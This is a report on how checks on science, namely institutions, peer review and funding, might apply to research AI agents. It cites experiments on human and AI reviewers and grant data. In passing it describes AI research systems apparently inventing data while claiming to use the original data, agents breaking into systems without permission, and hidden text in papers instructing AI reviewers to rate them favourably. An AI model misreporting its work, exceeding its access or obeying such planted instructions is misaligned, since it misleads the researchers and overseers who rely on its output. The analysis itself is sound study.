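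### What weapons programmes show

State weapons programmes are a hard test for the idea that ordinary motives keep science safe. Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation founded in the 1970s, presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. It employed thousands of people and worked on turning diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons, although the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. Its scientists were probably not much crueller than scientists elsewhere. They had salaries, colleagues and hopes of promotion, and some thought they were defending their country. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head, later said he had believed the United States had a similar programme.

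Biopreparat is an equally difficult case for anyone who trusts institutions to restrain research. It had funders, managers, safety rules and a career ladder, and all of them helped it develop weapons. Secrecy made it hard for staff to object. Western governments learned much more about the programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Pasechnik came forward as Fisher would hope, but the programme had already run for about fifteen years.

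Refusal was also rare under a democratic government, in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in 1944, once he learned that Germany was not going to have a bomb. Few if any of his colleagues left for the same reason, even though many of them had joined because they feared a German bomb.

These cases weaken the claim about motives but fit the claim about individual power. No scientist could have carried out either programme alone. Soviet officials had to recruit and supervise thousands of specialists, any one of whom might defect. A government with sufficiently capable research AI would need fewer specialists, and could perhaps run a programme whose purpose only a few people knew.

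The cases also suggest a reply to the view that institutions matter little. An institution that can set thousands of ordinary people to work on weapons strongly influences what scientists do, and a different institution could presumably direct the same people towards something better. But the checks have to come from outside the organisation. The 1972 treaty provided for no routine inspections, so its members had no regular way to discover what Biopreparat was doing. If AI does lack the motives that restrain most people, that is a reason to want stronger outside checks on it, though it doesn't show that they would work.

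### Safeguards before autonomy

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, argue that developers should put controlling risk ahead of increasing autonomy. They expect no single technical safeguard to be enough, so they combine rules for people, training for AI systems and feedback from the environment where the systems act.

The rules for people would resemble those for cars. Developers would need certification before building AI scientists, and users would need training and a licence. Committees with expertise in AI safety would review autonomous research much as institutional review boards review clinical studies, but they would carry out standardised risk assessments instead of relying on researchers to disclose the risks.

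Alignment training is meant to do for AI some of what shared motives do for people. Agents are harder to align than chatbots because a series of individually harmless steps can add up to something dangerous. A malicious user could exploit this by asking for harmless components one at a time. Tang and colleagues want agents to learn from step-by-step records of how experts work, but such records are scarce because scientists publish their results and not the thousands of small decisions that led to them.

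Feedback from the environment would catch some of the remaining errors. An agent would practise in a simulated laboratory, where it could learn that mishandling a pathogen contaminates the room without causing any real contamination. In a real laboratory it would begin with low-risk tasks and gain more freedom as it met safety targets. A committee of human experts might have to approve each request to use a critical tool.

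This combination answers both arguments better than rules alone, because it also tries to shape the AI's dispositions and limits what it can do. The three parts could still fail together if the experts who write the rules, judge the training and build the simulation all overlook the same danger. Resnik and colleagues warn that a model trained on moral examples may reflect its developers' biases, misjudge dilemmas unlike anything in its training, or fail to see that research towards a vaccine could help someone make a virus that resists vaccines. Tang and colleagues propose a framework but do not test it, and they concede that more thorough checks slow the work.

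### The disputed facts

Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about five questions that evidence could help answer, though the answers may differ by field.

AI reviewers may not be independent of the AI they review. Resnik and colleagues worry that AI systems reviewing one another's work will reinforce shared biases. Mo adds that someone would then have to verify the verifier, and that the chain has to end with human judgement. An experimenter could measure how much AI reviewers' errors overlap by planting faults in a set of papers. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults and their errors are independent, about 4% of the faults should get past both. If nearly 20% do, the second reviewer catches almost nothing that the first missed.

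Withholding resources gives institutions more leverage over laboratory science than over mathematics or computing research. Even where institutions control access, AI agents can break into systems without permission, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Human approval may not keep pace with research agents. Mo describes an agent that tries 10,000 configurations overnight. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Mo estimates that the gap between what agents produce and what people can check could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. That range assumes that the length of tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months while people's capacity to check stays the same. The camp that wants to rebuild the checks expects software to increase that capacity, and a reviewer might not need to see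 most of the 10,000 configurations. The harder problem is picking out the few that matter without examining them all.

Operators of research agents clearly have something to lose, at least where a regulator or court can reach them. Researchers could test whether penalties change an agent's own behaviour by raising the penalty for cheating and observing whether the agent cheats less or merely hides it better.

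Turnover may be hard to impose on research AI. Fisher calls the human lifespan the ultimate limit on a person's power, and warns that an AI system that faithfully represented one person's values might enforce them forever. Software should be easier to replace in one way, since an operator can switch off a model in minutes, while a university may need years to remove a tenured professor. But a new model that learned from the old one's work might continue it in much the same way, and it is unclear who could force an operator to retire a system that was still producing good results.

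## Peer review and AI reviewers

Peer review is one of the few checks on scientists that researchers have tested in controlled experiments. Any replacement would have to do at least as well as peer review did in those experiments, where it performed worse than many people outside science assume. Newer studies examine AI systems as authors and as reviewers.

### From submission to decision

A journal editor first reads each manuscript and rejects many immediately. The rest go to two or three researchers in the field, who write reports, usually without pay. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes, based on their advice. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools the results of several trials, reports that reviewers in a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, spent a little under two hours on each report on average.

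Conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work, follow similar steps on a fixed timetable. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 process at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Authors submitted 9,122 anonymous papers by 28 May. Senior researchers called area chairs recommended reviewers, and by 3 August almost every paper had at least three reviews. The authors had a week to respond. The reviewers then discussed the paper, and the area chair recommended a decision for more senior chairs to confirm. The conference accepted about a quarter of the papers and notified authors on 28 September.

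Peer review comes after the experiment, so it cannot prevent a hazardous one. By 2011, research groups in Wisconsin and Rotterdam had already altered bird flu viruses to spread between ferrets through the air. They submitted two papers on the work that year, one to *Nature* and one to *Science*. An American biosecurity advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that might help someone repeat the experiments. The board changed its advice the next year after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers.

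Journals can still refuse to publish dangerous findings. In 2003 a group of editors declared that a paper should be changed or left unpublished if its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society. Few journals have said how often they do this, so it is hard to tell how much their screening catches.

The 2021 NeurIPS conference offers some indirect evidence, because two separate committees reviewed 882 of its papers. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the reviewers shared some idea of what was worrying, but a worrying paper could easily have passed unflagged. Beygelzimer and colleagues blame the disagreement on uncertainty about which papers to flag. Biosecurity specialists might agree more often, but most reviewers don't have that expertise.

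A journal's refusal to publish also constrains only those who need to publish in journals. Scientists usually do for their careers, but the operator of a research AI may not. AI companies already release some results without outside review.

### What human reviewers catch

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors in a paper and count how many they find. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight.

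The trial also tested two popular reforms by hiding the authors' identities from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports. Neither change affected how many weaknesses reviewers found. Signing a report puts the reviewer's reputation at risk. If that risk doesn't make people better at finding errors, an AI reviewer's lack of a reputation may matter less than its skill.

A larger trial gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each containing nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers, in person or with a self-taught package, made little difference. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, also concluded that training may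 improve error detection only slightly.

These counts probably understate what reviewers can do. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws has enough reason to recommend rejection and may stop looking. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, an error that can invalidate a whole trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

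Fabricated data, unlike planted errors, may not be visible in the manuscript, and reviewers generally assume that authors report honestly what they did. *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, cites two fraudulent stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk, published in *Science*, as a well-known example of peer review failing to detect fraud.

### Two committees, one paper

The NeurIPS experiments tested whether reviewers agree with one another. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers (25.9%) that completed the process. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). If both committees had accepted the same share of papers but chosen them at random, they would have disagreed about 35.1%.

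The committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. In both years, one committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A higher bar for acceptance would have raised that share. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, with only 3 in common. The pattern probably extends beyond those two years. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of reviews from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, simulated pairs of committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement rate matched the rate NeurIPS measured in 2021.

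Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, who ran the 2014 experiment, traced the disagreement to individual opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

where f_i is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b_j is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε_ij is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, the model put the variance of f at 1.28 and the variance of ε at 1.27. Once the organisers had corrected for generosity, about half the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

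Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with citations. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that they could trace to other outlets, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but if Cortes and Lawrence are right, a rejection carries more information about a paper's quality than an acceptance does.

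They also warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but choose the wrong papers. Since reviewers will make some errors, it may be better for the errors to vary, so that no type of paper is always rejected. A single AI model that reviewed every submission could be far more consistent than NeurIPS committees, but an author whose work it misjudged would face the same mistake at every venue.

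A second committee can also catch what the first one missed. The organisers in 2021 planned to accept any paper that either committee wanted to accept, but they rejected four of these for what they considered a fatal flaw. Those four papers would have been published if only one committee had reviewed them.

### How AI-written papers have fared

Some papers by AI systems have already passed peer review. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, a conference accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from Autoscience Institute, and the reviewers didn't know that an AI system had written them. People had contributed to the papers to varying degrees. The Japanese company Sakana AI built another system, The AI Scientist, which is the subject of a 2026 paper in *Nature*. Its developers submitted three manuscripts by its second version to a workshop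 at ICLR 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. They withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference.

These results show that AI systems can write papers that reviewers accept, but they are weaker evidence of how often the systems do good research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many papers, announce the successes and keep quiet about the failures. In the 2021 NeurIPS data, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. An operator who submitted ten papers of that standard could therefore expect one or two acceptances. A human team could take years to write that many papers.

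For a stricter test, Kirgis and colleagues found two research teams with papers under submission to NeurIPS that were not yet public. They gave an AI agent the central question of each paper, but not the team's findings, and allowed it six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and access to computing power for experiments. Members of each team, who knew the question best, then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a leading conference.

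The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had read the literature, fixed technical faults and run hundreds of experiments without help. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small or weak tests. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no usable signal existed. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit. A second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted one of the questions and failed in much the same ways.

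The graders may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and because they had answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Still, the graders could see faults that a reviewer with two hours and less expertise might have missed. Carl's acceptances and these rejections are compatible because the tasks, the systems and the intensity of the review all differed.

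Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results, but other systems have done so. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Undark that he and his colleagues had tested systems on a dataset with added noise, which made perfect accuracy impossible. The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%. It and another system had apparently invented data in some runs while stating in the paper that they had used the original. Shah wants journals and conferences to audit the logs and code behind AI research. At present, they often couldn't do this. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

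Reviewers have relied on clear, confident writing as a sign that an author was careful, but an analysis of 264,125 papers, summarised in the newsletter *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* (2026), found that it no longer indicates quality in papers written with the help of language models. The newsletter also describes an audit of 6,957 submissions to the journal *Organization Science*, in which papers written with AI help were less likely to be accepted. Human reviewers evidently still caught some problems, at least in papers with human authors.

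### How good AI reviewers are

Most tests of AI reviewers compare their scores with human scores. This is a weak test because human scores often don't match each other, as the NeurIPS experiments show. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared individual criticisms instead. They collected human reviews of 82 papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals, and had three AI models review the manuscripts as first submitted. Then 45 scientists in the relevant fields spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

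| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human, while the other two models were too close to the best human to separate. No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the models' criticisms, and the scientists judged roughly four in five of those to be correct.

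The AI and human reviews were not quite comparable, because Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms and asked for supporting quotations. They regard the limit as a handicap, but it may also have helped by pushing the models to choose their strongest points, while human reviewers often list small corrections too. Importance is also partly a matter of taste, and two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its importance only 60% of the time. Every paper in the study was eventually good enough to be published, so the results don't show how well the models would detect fraud or reject worthless work.

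Unlike the human reviewers, the models often didn't know the accepted methods of a small field, lost track of material spread over long papers and supplements, and treated minor problems as serious. The first weakness matters especially for research AI. If an agent chooses a method that looks reasonable but that specialists know to be unreliable, a reviewer with the same gap in its knowledge will probably approve it.

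Kirgis and colleagues saw a different problem when their agents sought AI reviews of their own drafts. One reviewer, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But it listed the most damaging faults among many small ones, and the agents treated them all alike, adding caveats when they should have changed the experiment. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the stricter reviewers could recognise a good one.

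Authors can also write for the reviewer they expect. In 2025 journalists at Nikkei found research papers containing hidden text that told AI systems to review them favourably. A human reader would not see the text, but software that processed the whole file might follow it. Software can remove hidden text fairly easily, but it is harder to prevent authors from learning which style or claims a particular model favours. This is particularly hard when the author is an AI system that can submit a thousand drafts to a copy of the reviewer and keep the one with the best score. Human reviewers have preferences too, but authors cannot test that many drafts on them.

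### When reviewers miss the same faults

A second reviewer, like any second check, adds little if it misses the same things as the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of serious faults, together they miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) when their errors are independent, but 30% when they always miss the same faults.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share *q* of faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

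q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers together miss 19.5%. That is more than twice the figure for independent reviewers.

Reviewers with nothing else in common can still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone. If half of all faults are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, and the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50%, then each reviewer misses 30% overall. But two reviewers who work separately will both miss 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% of the total. Human reviewers clearly have this problem. In the *BMJ* trial, they noticed some planted errors much more often than others, and missed about 71% on average in the first paper. Even if their misses had been independent, three reviewers would together have overlooked about 36% of the errors, and the true share was probably higher.

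AI reviewers have further reasons to make the same mistakes. Different companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and copies of one model have identical training. In Kim and colleagues' study, a criticism from one AI model matched a criticism from another 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Kim and colleagues used another AI model to decide which criticisms matched, after checking it against people's judgments of 164 pairs of criticisms.

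That overlap shows that AI models tend to notice the same things, which makes it likely that they also overlook the same things. It doesn't measure shared errors directly, because two excellent reviewers would also overlap heavily if both found most of the faults. Comparing the models with people gives better evidence. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. Even among the human criticisms that the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported, the models raised only 59%, so an author with no human reviewers would have missed the other 41%.

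Replacing one human reviewer with an AI model reduced the variety of the reviews much less. An AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human reviewer's points, and another human raised 26%. A panel of two people and one AI model would therefore be about as varied as a panel of three people. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

An AI author adds another source of shared error, because a reviewer built on the same model may miss the same mistakes. Ding and colleagues mention an early case in which the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that the language model GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it judged its own work. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the newer agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did criticise their own papers, so models can recognise some of their own faults. But a second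 opinion matters most for the faults a model doesn't recognise, and another copy of the same model is unlikely to catch those.

A conference could make its reviewers more independent by using models from several developers, giving each a different task and keeping at least one human specialist on the panel. It could also rely less on reviewers' opinions. A reviewer who reruns the code may find a fault that everyone who only read the paper would miss, and in mathematics a proof checker doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of whether an argument looks right.

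### What depends on slow authors

Peer review has survived rapid growth before. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and more than five times as many in 2021, yet two committees reviewing the same papers disagreed about as often in both years. One reason may be that the number of reviewers grew almost in proportion, from 1,474 to more than 8,000. People who write papers can also review them, so the supply of reviewers grows with the field. Research AI breaks this link because one person with many agents can submit a hundred papers but adds only one reviewer.

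Growth had caused problems even before that. Kirgis and colleagues note that conferences now match papers to reviewers automatically, and that many reviews come from inexperienced people or from researchers in other specialities. Kim and colleagues mention reports of generic comments and inflated scores where reviewers have used AI carelessly. An organiser may think a paper has three human reviewers when it has one person and two chatbots, and so expect more variety in the reviews than there is.

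Conferences and journals have started to use AI reviewers openly. AAAI, a large AI conference, had AI systems review all 22,977 submissions to the main track of its 2026 meeting, and the medical journal *NEJM AI* has tried AI reviews in a fast-track process. These systems can keep pace with any number of authors, and can inspect code and check references, which human reviewers often skip when short of time. A cap on submissions per author would also limit the total, provided operators couldn't evade it with false identities.

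Peer review relies on human slowness mostly to limit the number of submissions. People take months to produce a paper, which keeps the queue short enough for volunteers and makes it hard to keep submitting until a lenient panel accepts something. AI reviewers can handle a longer queue, but authors would still benefit from repeated attempts, and those who can test drafts on the reviewing model beforehand gain a further advantage. Organisers could reduce both advantages by charging for submissions, recording failed attempts and keeping the choice of reviewing models secret.

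Error detection depends much less on slowness. Human reviewers already miss most planted errors, and current AI models can match or beat many of them on individual criticisms. Error detection needs a reviewer who knows something the author doesn't, or who fails in different ways. Human scientists provide some of this without anyone planning it, because they trained in different places, use different methods and often compete with the author. Anyone building a panel of AI reviewers would have to create those differences deliberately, then test the panel with planted errors to see whether the differences were real.

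## Research funding and computing budgets

Few scientists or university departments could pay for their research alone, so a funder can stop a study from starting and can often stop it partway through. Peer reviewers, by contrast, see a study once it is finished.

### How a grant limits a scientist

Other scientists rank the proposals, and a funder typically pays for the highest-ranked ones until the money runs out. A winner gets a fixed sum for a fixed period. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, usually lasts three to five years. NIH normally releases the money in yearly instalments and expects a progress report before each one. When the grant ends, the scientist has to compete again for a renewal.

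Most grant applications fail. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) records 62,592 applications for research project grants and 8,161 awards, a success rate of 13.0%, down from 21.3% two years earlier. The rate fell between 2024 and 2025 even though NIH spent 3% more on these grants. Applications rose, and NIH made fewer but larger awards, partly because it paid for more of them in advance. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* (2026) puts the success rate at UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, at around 19%.

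A funder's refusal can force an established laboratory to close. NIH (2026) keeps a separate count of "at-risk" investigators, who will have no major grant the following year unless they win one. In 2025, 8,740 of them applied for a new standard grant, and 1,475 (17%) got one. Some of the others may have renewed an old grant or found money elsewhere, but the rest had to shrink their groups or close them.

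Paying in advance gives scientists more security, but it probably weakens the funder's control. A funder that still holds next year's money can withhold it, but one that has already paid must suspend the grant or try to recover the money.

### What the renewal cycle does to research

Scientists who expect to need a grant renewal choose projects likely to produce results in time. Requarth argues that this makes them avoid risk, and cites a 2015 Pew survey in which 69% of the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed said that a focus on quick results had too much influence on the direction of research.

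The best-known evidence that funding terms change what scientists do comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). The paper compared NIH grantees with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder that supports people instead of particular projects. At the time, HHMI appointed investigators for five years, was lenient at their first review, and gave those it dropped about two years of money to wind down. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and predefined goals, and scientists who weren't renewed lost the money at once.

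HHMI chooses scientists who are already successful, so comparing them directly with other scientists would mostly show that it chooses well. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI investigators, and compared how each group's work changed over time. The HHMI investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and also moved into new lines of research, which suggests that the programme changed what they studied. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

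The study can't show how much of the difference came from the longer cycle, because HHMI also gave its investigators more freedom and was more tolerant of failure. The blog Nintil says the effect may be too good to be true, and that a programme for a small elite probably wouldn't work as well for most scientists. Still, the results give reason to doubt that more frequent review is always better. It can stop bad work sooner, but it also pushes people towards safe projects.

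### The pause on gain-of-function research

Funders can also withhold money from a whole class of experiments. In October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. According to the US health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), the pause covered experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses that scientists could reasonably expect to make the viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between mammals through the air.

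The government stopped work under contract immediately, but only asked grant holders to pause. They had a strong reason to agree, because under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) they would get no further instalments for the affected work. NIH continued to accept proposals for such experiments. If reviewers noticed one, NIH recorded it but left the proposal's score unchanged, so a dangerous project could still get an excellent score. Staff then decided separately whether the pause applied and whether the scientist could use the money for something else.

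NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Its director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. The rules allowed an exception if the head of the funding agency judged the work urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government expected to need 12 months to write a new policy, but the pause lasted 38. It ended in December 2017, when a new framework for reviewing such proposals took effect. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* reported that some projects were out of date by then and others needed new proposals. The latest American policy on high-risk life sciences research dates from 2026.

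The pause shows that a funder can halt work it considers too dangerous, even after approving it. But it applied only to US government money, so foreign governments, companies and charities could still pay for the same experiments. The pause also exempted computer modelling, work on isolated genes, and the study of natural viruses unless the work was likely to make them more dangerous. The exemption for modelling would matter more with research AI, which could do much of the design work before anyone handled a virus.

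The effect of a funding ban depends heavily on who interprets its terms. Some disputed work abroad continued because officials decided that the pause didn't cover it. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, describes how an NIH committee reached this decision about coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, China. Critics reject NIH's account. Some of the hybrid viruses made there later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice with human genes, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because the rule depended on what scientists could reasonably expect beforehand.

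### What a grant would be for research AI

For research AI, the nearest equivalent of a grant is a budget with three parts. A computing quota limits the system's hours of processor time. An allocation of laboratory time lets it book instruments or send experiments to an automated laboratory. Purchasing authority lets it order materials, perhaps only from approved suppliers and up to a set price. The operator or an outside funder could set all three to expire on a certain date and renew them only after a review.

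Control over computing time is in one way stronger than control over grants. A human scientist who loses funding can still think, write papers and borrow equipment, but a research AI that loses its computing time stops working, whether or not it cares about its future. This check's effectiveness therefore depends less on the researcher's motives than that of most other checks.

Fear of losing a grant affects what scientists do between reviews, but research AI may have no such fear. If developers trained a system to seek renewal, it might choose safe, minor projects, as many human grantees do, or make its results look better than they were. Otherwise, the budget would limit how much the system could do before the next review but wouldn't influence how it spent the money.

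The limit is tighter in fields that rely on physical tests, which stay expensive even when ideas cost almost nothing. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that some tests have become more expensive. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, a trend researchers call Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law about the steady improvement of computer chips). More money can't speed up some other tests. Testing a drought-resistant crop designed by an AI system, for example, takes at least one growing season.

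A biology experiment may need a machine, a reagent and a technician, and a funder can therefore intervene by withholding any of them. The same paper points out that if these resources are sold separately, an AI system might win an auction for time on an instrument and then fail to get the chemicals for the experiment. It suggests auctions in which systems bid for complete packages. Packages would also help oversight, because a reviewer who sees the instrument and the chemicals together can more easily tell what the experiment is.

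In mathematics and software, which need few physical tests, the computing quota is almost the only budget a funder can control. It can still be a real limit, because hard problems may take a great deal of computing. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of OpenAI using a large number of agents, running on the most advanced models, to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a quota limits only the amount of computing. Someone still has to find out what the computing is for, because checking a proof and designing a toxin can use the same amount.

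### Reviews by date and by use

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human group does 1,000 experiments between funding renewals, which come every four years, and that each review takes 20 hours of expert time. An AI system in the same field does 1,000 experiments a week. If it is also reviewed every four years, it will do about 208,000 experiments between reviews. Reviewing it after every 1,000 experiments would instead take 20 hours of expert time a week.

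| Arrangement | Experiments between reviews | Reviews in four years | Expert time in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human group, review every four years | 1,000 | 1 | 20 hours |
| AI system, review every four years | 208,000 | 1 | 20 hours |
| AI system, review every 10,000 experiments | 10,000 | about 21 | about 420 hours |
| AI system, review every 1,000 experiments | 1,000 | 208 | 4,160 hours |

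If the funder keeps the four-year cycle, the AI system does 208 times as much work before anyone decides whether it should continue. If the work became dangerous or worthless in the tenth week, the system could run another 198,000 experiments before the review.

A review after every 1,000 experiments restores the original limit, but the experts have to meet every week. Reviewing 100 systems would take 104,000 hours a year, or about 58 people working full-time at 1,800 hours each. Reviewing 100 human groups would take only 500 hours a year. A review after every 10,000 experiments would cut the work by nine-tenths but allow ten times as many experiments between reviews.

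A fixed sum of money can force a review even if the rules schedule reviews only by date. If a grant pays for 1,000 experiments, an AI system that runs them all in a week has to ask for more money. This works well when every experiment needs an expensive reagent, but badly in computing research, where a sum that seems modest to a funder may buy an enormous number of tests.

Software could do some of the reviewing, as in Tomašev and colleagues' scheme for allocating computing time. In the example, it might review the AI system every week while experts checked one week in 20 at random. The experts would then need about 210 hours over the four years. But if the software missed a problem that the experts would have caught, they would take 20 weeks on average to find it, and the AI system would run about 20,000 experiments in that time.

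The budget could also be released in stages, as in drug development, where small trials come before large ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing ideas first on a computer, then in small studies, and only later at full scale. People could review the project each time it moved to a more expensive stage, and most ideas would fail before reaching one.

All of these rules use size or cost to decide what people should review more closely, but a dangerous experiment can be small and cheap. The 2014 pause applied to about 20 projects at an agency that supports tens of thousands, and the criterion was what each project might do to a virus. A funder of research AI would likewise need a rule that some requests go to human reviewers because of their content, even if the work would use only a minute of computing time.

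### Applications written by AI

Requarth quotes a former NIH official's estimate that American scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration, and notes that grant applications have grown from four pages in the 1950s to more than 100. AI can now do much of the writing, so the work of preparing applications limits their number less than it used to. NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled principal investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

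NIH responded by limiting each principal investigator to six applications per year, starting with those due on 25 September 2025. The limit covers new proposals, renewals and resubmissions, but not training grants or conference grants. NIH expected it to affect few people, since most investigators already submitted fewer than six.

The limit matters because submitting more applications greatly improves an investigator's chance of winning a grant. If each application had a 13% chance of success, independent of the others, an investigator who submitted six would have a 57% chance of winning at least one grant. With 40 applications, the chance would be over 99%. One person's applications are not independent, and mass-produced ones may be worse than average, but someone who can write another proposal with almost no effort has little reason to stop applying.

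NIH also will not treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. If NIH discovers this after making an award, it can suspend or end the grant and refer the case for a misconduct investigation. Researchers may still use AI for limited help. A university can pass the duty on to its researchers. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, for example, requires each principal investigator to certify an application before it goes to NIH.

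The US National Science Foundation took a milder approach in December 2023, when it encouraged applicants to state whether and how they had used generative AI. Both agencies have also restricted reviewers' use of AI tools, mainly to keep proposals confidential. As a result, AI speeds up the writing of proposals more than the reviewing.

NIH's limit of six applications per person per year is easier to enforce than its rule on originality. NIH can count applications, but software that detects AI-written text makes mistakes, and an applicant can rewrite a machine's idea in their own words. Neither rule was designed for research AI. Even a good proposal devised by an AI system would break the originality rule, so a person would have to conceal its origin to get it accepted. If funders accepted such proposals, a limit per person would work only if a real scientist had to take responsibility for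 each one. Otherwise, an operator who registered 100 agents as separate applicants could submit 600 proposals a year.

NIH's figures for 2025 don't yet show whether the limit works, because the financial year ended five days after it took effect. Applications rose by 12.9% that year, but the figures don't show how much of the rise was due to AI, since scientists whose proposals fail also have good reason to submit more.

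### Where control over money fails

A single funder has little control over a researcher who can go to another. Suppose five funders consider a dangerous project, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing it. The chance that all five refuse is about 59% (0.9⁵), so the project gets money about 41% of the time. Having several funders is useful when one wrongly rejects a good idea. To stop a dangerous project, the funders have to agree on a rule, as the US government made its agencies do in 2014. An AI company that owns its computers and pays for its own research has no outside funder to refuse it.

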